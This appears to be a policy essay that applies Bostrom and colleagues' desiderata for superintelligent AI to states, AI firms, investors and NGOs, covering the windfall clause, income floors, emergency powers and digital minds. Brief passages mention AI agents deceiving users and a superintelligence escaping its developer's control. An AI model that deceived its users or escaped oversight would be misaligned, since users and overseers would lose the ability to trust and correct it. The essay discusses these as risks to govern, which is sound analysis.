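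Adjustment can become an excuse, however. A firm could call almost any inconvenient demand politically unrealistic, and a government could claim it lacked money while subsidising data centres. Anyone applying a principle to an actor therefore has to specify what would count as a breach and which parts of the job the actor cannot do alone.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments have faced a similar problem since the climate convention of 1992, which adopted "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a guiding principle. Every state has to help protect the climate, but how much it must do depends on its past and present emissions and on its means. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice said the principle affects how existing obligations are interpreted but creates no new ones. The duty to prevent serious environmental harm is a duty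 of conduct, meaning that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it but does not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. The same measures could therefore be enough for a poor state but not for a rich one.

This reasoning applies well to AI, since the United States could inspect a frontier developer far more thoroughly than Kenya could. The court also affirmed a duty to cooperate, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. That concern applies at least as strongly to a race between AI developers.

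Climate law is a weaker guide in other respects. The court was interpreting the duties of states, so its opinion assigns no duties directly to pension funds or evaluators. It also called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", but experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duties to regulate AI, it is unclear whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or only guides and justifies what they do. The court also declined to apply the rule that polluters should pay, because the climate treaties do not contain it. The case for making AI firms compensate the people they endanger will therefore need a moral argument or a new law.

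Some proposals for AI divide duties among different kinds of organisation. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) makes developers responsible for training, testing and documentation, and organisations that use AI responsible for local monitoring and human oversight. Regulators handle standards, liability and enforcement, while civil society supplies criticism and democratic pressure. The paper lists no duties for investors, a gap it shares with the World Internet Conference's scheme.

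The conference usefully adds that while leading developers should assess and govern the risks of frontier models, the people affected should keep the right to supervise. It also reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. If only the countries that took part decided how to divide the duties, they would have an obvious motive to keep their own duties light.

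### AI safety

AI safety, as Bostrom and colleagues define it, requires techniques that make superintelligent AI behave as intended without excessive cost or delay. It also requires conditions that encourage developers to use those techniques and to be careful.

| Actor | Compliance | Breach | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Sets minimum standards, pays for inspectors and makes firms liable for harm | Ignores a serious danger it knows about, or exempts its own military projects from every check | Bind developers abroad |
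| AI firm | Holds back a model that it cannot show to be safe enough | Hides a failed test, or drops a safeguard because a rival has | Reduce the risk from every other firm's models |
| Investor | Lets a firm delay without penalty when a model fails a test | Ties payment to a deployment date, whatever the tests find | Check the tests, or stop others from investing |
| NGO | Tests models and explains publicly what the firm kept from it | Softens a finding to protect its access or funding | Compel access or block a release |

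Money and staff are poor measures of compliance. Bostrom and colleagues would judge a policy by the "quality-adjusted effort" it devotes to safety. A firm with 200 people who stop its chatbot from swearing may do less for safety than a firm with 50 who study why agents deceive their users. Outsiders can count employees much more easily than they can judge the quality of their work, so the firm also needs evaluators who understand the work.

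The condition about cost creates a duty to share cheap safety methods. Suppose a firm discovers a cheap way to control AI agents and keeps it as a trade secret. Its own models may be safe, but its rivals' models will be more dangerous than they need to be. Publishing the method would serve the principle better, unless it would also help rivals build more capable systems.

Resources also vary within each group, and a start-up can't run as many tests as Google. But some breaches take no resources to avoid. A poor state would be in breach if it attracted a data centre by promising never to inspect it, and so would a start-up if it concealed a result that had alarmed its own staff. The principle of AI safety therefore applies unchanged to all four actors, although their duties differ. Each can help make a disaster less likely without first gaining authority over the others.

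### The income floor in current money

Universal benefit means everyone exposed to the risk gets some share of the gains, and epsilon-magnanimity sets a minimum for that share. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated this minimum with $40,000 a year for everyone, funded by 5% of world output.

The table repeats that calculation with 2026 projections from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and a population of about 8.3 billion. World output is $126.3tn at market exchange rates, or $222.8tn at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. American prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, so the last column raises the income to $53,000 to match.

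| | Original sum | 2026, same $40,000 | 2026, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6bn | 8.3bn | 8.3bn |
| Yearly cost | $304tn | $332tn | $440tn |
| World output needed | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion | $8.8 quadrillion |
| Growth needed, market rates | 75-fold | 53-fold | 70-fold |
| Growth needed, purchasing power parity | 48-fold | 30-fold | 40-fold |

Most of the apparent progress at market rates since 2017 is inflation. At the 3.1% growth the IMF projects for 2026, a fortyfold increase would take about 120 years. If safe AI raised growth to 30% a year, as one economic model of extinction risk assumes, it would take about 14 years.

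A floor does not have to wait that long. Five percent of this year's output would give everyone about $760, or roughly $2 a day. That would change little for most Americans, but it would double the income of someone who lives on $2 a day. So it is fair to ask an actor that promises generosity only after superintelligence arrives why it gives nothing now.

### Taxes and the windfall clause

States can fund a floor by taxing AI profits and paying the money out, but sharing it with foreigners is difficult. If the US government raised $200bn from AI firms, it could give about $590 to every American or $24 to everyone in the world, and only Americans can vote for it. A state that let its firms endanger the whole world but shared the proceeds only at home would breach the principle of universal benefit, however generous its welfare system. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global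 economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports the IMF's concern that the AI boom is already widening economic divides.

A single state also can't easily tax firms that can move their profits elsewhere. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a chapter on how one country's corporate taxes affect others, including through tax competition. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%, but the United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its multinationals.

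An AI firm could adopt a windfall clause without waiting for governments. The clause is a binding contract to give away part of the firm's profits if they ever become enormous. The encyclopaedia entry *Windfall clause* credits the idea to Bostrom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version with rates that rise like those of an income tax. Dafoe and Flynn were among the co-authors, and OpenAI helped to fund the work.

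| Part of the firm's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profits equalled 2% of world output would owe 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. In 2026 that would be $264bn out of $2.5tn, enough for $32 per person. To fund the whole income floor, which takes 5% of world output, a single firm would need profits of about 16.4% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine one firm passing even 10%. The illustrative clause is best suited to a monopoly, because it would raise much less from a competitive industry that was just as rich. If four equal firms shared the same total profit as a single firm, they would face lower rates and together owe only about half as much.

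No AI firm is close to the higher rates. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue were profit, it would come to about 0.05% of world output, and Anthropic would owe nothing. The plan is for firms to sign while a windfall is unlikely and the expected cost is therefore low. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this low cost, together with the goodwill a firm would gain, makes the promise compatible with directors' duties under American company law. They also warn that a firm will become less willing to sign once it has a clear prospect of winning. A few firms are already well ahead, so the best time to ask them may be passing.

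A firm that had signed could try to escape its commitment by assigning its profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that had not signed. The contract could cover the whole corporate group and count the proceeds of a sale as profit. Investors are a more serious problem, since they may prefer a rival that has promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares that rank below those of new investors. They admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it inevitably favours less public-spirited firms.

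The clause would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most, because a firm that earned more than 1% of world output would be one of the most powerful organisations on Earth. It might bribe or threaten the people meant to hold it to its promise. One proposed remedy is to give the recipients any AI that would help the firm in court. That is sensible, but a court would need to be able to make the firm hand the AI over.

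### Pledges and capped returns

The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their equity is more immediate than a windfall clause because it doesn't depend on record profits. But it is much narrower, since the pledged shares, worth about $112bn, are only about 7.5% of the company. Divided equally, the money would give everyone in the world a single payment of about $13.50. The founders could also honour the pledge by giving all the money to American universities. The pledge is an impressive act of philanthropy, but it does not guarantee the girl in Azerbaijan a share, which universal benefit requires.

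Investors can comply by accepting a limit on what they earn. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. After the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit instead had a stake of about 26%. Suppose investors had put in $10bn under the cap. If the company eventually paid out $1tn, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $260bn from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $10tn, the nonprofit would get $9tn under the cap but only $2.6tn from the stake. The stake is better for the nonprofit if the payout is below about $1.35tn, and the cap is better above that, including in the extreme success that epsilon-magnanimity is about.

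An investor breaches the principle if it makes its funding conditional on removing such a limit, as SoftBank came close to doing before OpenAI's restructuring. But an investor that insists on a cap can't stop the firm from raising money from a less scrupulous one. American law also bars pension trustees from giving away members' returns, so they can buy capped shares only if the price is low enough to make up for the cap. In that case the seller bears the cost and the trustees give up nothing.

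NGOs have no windfall to share, although they might distribute someone else's. The $264bn in the example exceeds all the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024, and it would be alarming if a self-appointed board controlled that much. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of the decision-makers, or letting individuals challenge their decisions in court. An NGO would breach the principles if it steered the money towards its donors' favourite causes.

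Universal benefit therefore means something different for each actor. For states it means taxes and transfers, for firms a binding promise, for most investors a lower return, and for NGOs fair distribution. It cannot oblige pension trustees to give something up unless the law changes.

### Speed, or the capacity to slow events down

Bostrom and colleagues want a capacity either to make rapid decisions that take effect worldwide or to slow events until ordinary decision-making can keep up. Each can substitute for the other. Suppose that AI capabilities double every two months and a new law takes 24 months to pass, so capabilities double 12 times in the meantime. Passing the law in six months would cut this to three doublings, but so would slowing AI to one doubling every eight months. A 12-month law and a doubling every four months would achieve the same result, and neither lawmaking nor AI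 development would have to change as much.

A state complies if an official can lawfully halt a dangerous training run within hours and a court or legislature reviews the order soon afterwards. It is in breach if nobody has the authority to act in an emergency. A state can't halt a training run in another country, so governments would need to agree on joint procedures beforehand.

For an AI firm, compliance means being able to stop its own systems and warn others quickly. OpenAI took a month to send a warning after it had recorded the Medicare breach, and a firm that can release a model worldwide in an afternoon has no good excuse for such a delay. A firm cannot slow its rivals, at least not lawfully.

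Investors cannot order a safety pause, but they can agree in advance that one will not trigger penalties, so that the firm does not have to renegotiate its loans during a crisis. They would be in breach if they pressed the firm to restart before it had fixed the fault. NGOs cannot order a pause either, but they can settle in advance whom they may warn and how soon. They would be in breach if they held back a serious finding for their next annual report.

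Decisiveness is dangerous when the wrong people hold power. Bostrom and colleagues say that the ability to change constitutions quickly may be desirable, but in March 1933 Germany's parliament took one day to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Quick decisions are much safer when someone else can undo them. For example, a judge blocked the Trump administration's measures against Anthropic within a month.

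A firm's decisiveness is good when it is stopping its own work, but dangerous when its decision commits everyone else. If a private firm launched a superintelligence that then escaped its control, no court or new board could reverse that decision.

The principle applies to states as long as another institution can reverse their decisions. It requires only that firms stop and warn quickly, and that investors and NGOs not delay others.

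### Who may stabilise the world

Conditional stabilisation, which allows drastic measures only if nothing else would avert a catastrophe, is the most dangerous of the twelve desiderata to put into practice. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it could be worth favouring a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage to use if necessary, but they do not explain who decides when that condition is met.

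An ambitious ruler could declare an emergency of this kind when there is none. Suppose a real one has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and the ruler always declares it. Suppose the ruler also declares one, by mistake or out of ambition, in 5% of the years without a real emergency. Only about 17% of the declared emergencies would then be real. A 17% chance might justify a short halt to AI training, because a real emergency could kill everyone, but it would not justify a permanent world government.

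Time limits help only if somebody can enforce them. In the Roman republic, a consul could appoint a dictator to deal with an emergency, normally for no more than six months. The system worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar held the office without that limit because nobody in Rome could resist their armies. A government or firm that alone controlled superintelligence could also be too powerful for anyone to enforce a time limit on it.

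The principle also fails the universalizability test if it lets each actor act on its own judgement. If everyone who feared a catastrophe were free to seize control, each would have a reason to seize it first. A firm could also use the principle to excuse racing, by claiming that it had to win to protect the world from whoever else might win.

Less drastic measures are available. Bostrom and colleagues mention central control of a dangerous technology, or monitoring that would detect attempted misuse in time to stop it. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* calls global surveillance "terrible on the face of it" and suggests thinking about surveillance in more granular terms. Counting advanced chips, for example, would not require inspectors to read anyone's messages.

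For states, conditional stabilisation has to be a joint procedure agreed before any emergency. One body would declare the emergency and another would act, and the emergency powers would lapse unless a majority of the states renewed them. This might be too slow for a crisis lasting a few hours, so the states would also need to authorise a few reversible steps in advance, such as cutting power to a data centre.

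The principle fails for AI firms. A firm that used its AI to disable every rival's computers would be close to waging war, however sincere its reasons. Investors and NGOs have no better claim to such power. All three could still help, since a firm can switch off its own models, an investor can stop funding a reckless project, and an NGO can publish evidence that an emergency is real or invented.

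### Minds that nobody represents

Bostrom and colleagues also want society to govern AI so as to avoid or minimise the mistreatment of digital minds that can feel. Nobody knows whether any existing AI system can feel. The problem could arise long before superintelligence, because developers often create and discard large numbers of agents during training and might unintentionally produce one that could suffer. If a model had even a 1% chance of being able to suffer, running a million copies of it would mean a 1% chance of having created a million systems that could suffer.

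None of the four actors has a strong reason to speak for digital minds. Governments answer to voters, and a state that protected digital workers could lose business to one that did not. An AI firm knows most about its systems, but it also profits from their work, and investors gain when that work is cheap. NGOs are the most likely advocates, though a digital mind could not choose its advocate or dismiss a bad one.

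Animals were once in a similar position, and many people mocked the earliest laws against cruelty to them. Britain passed such a law in 1822, and two years later campaigners in London founded a society that paid inspectors and prosecuted offenders. Inspectors of digital minds would have a harder job, because a digital mind might suffer without any outward sign like the wounds on an ill-treated horse. Asking it would settle little, because a firm can train a model to claim or deny that it suffers.

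An advocate would also have to work out what its clients want. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be possible to build an AI as intelligent as a person that has no interest in being free, so copying the list of human rights could miss what matters to it. An AI's interests might conflict with AI safety, since an advocate might oppose deleting a dangerous model. A firm could often satisfy both sides by switching the model off and keeping its weights, in case people later concluded that they owed it something. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

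The principle of preventing the mistreatment of digital minds applies in theory to anyone who creates, funds or regulates them, but it doesn't currently work for any of the four actors. Those with a reason to look for mistreatment have no right of access to the minds, which leaves the job to those with little reason to find a problem. A state could change this by creating a public guardian with the power to inspect training runs, and by letting NGOs bring cases on behalf of digital minds. Until then, companies will mostly decide for themselves whether their models' distress is real, and they would lose money if it were.
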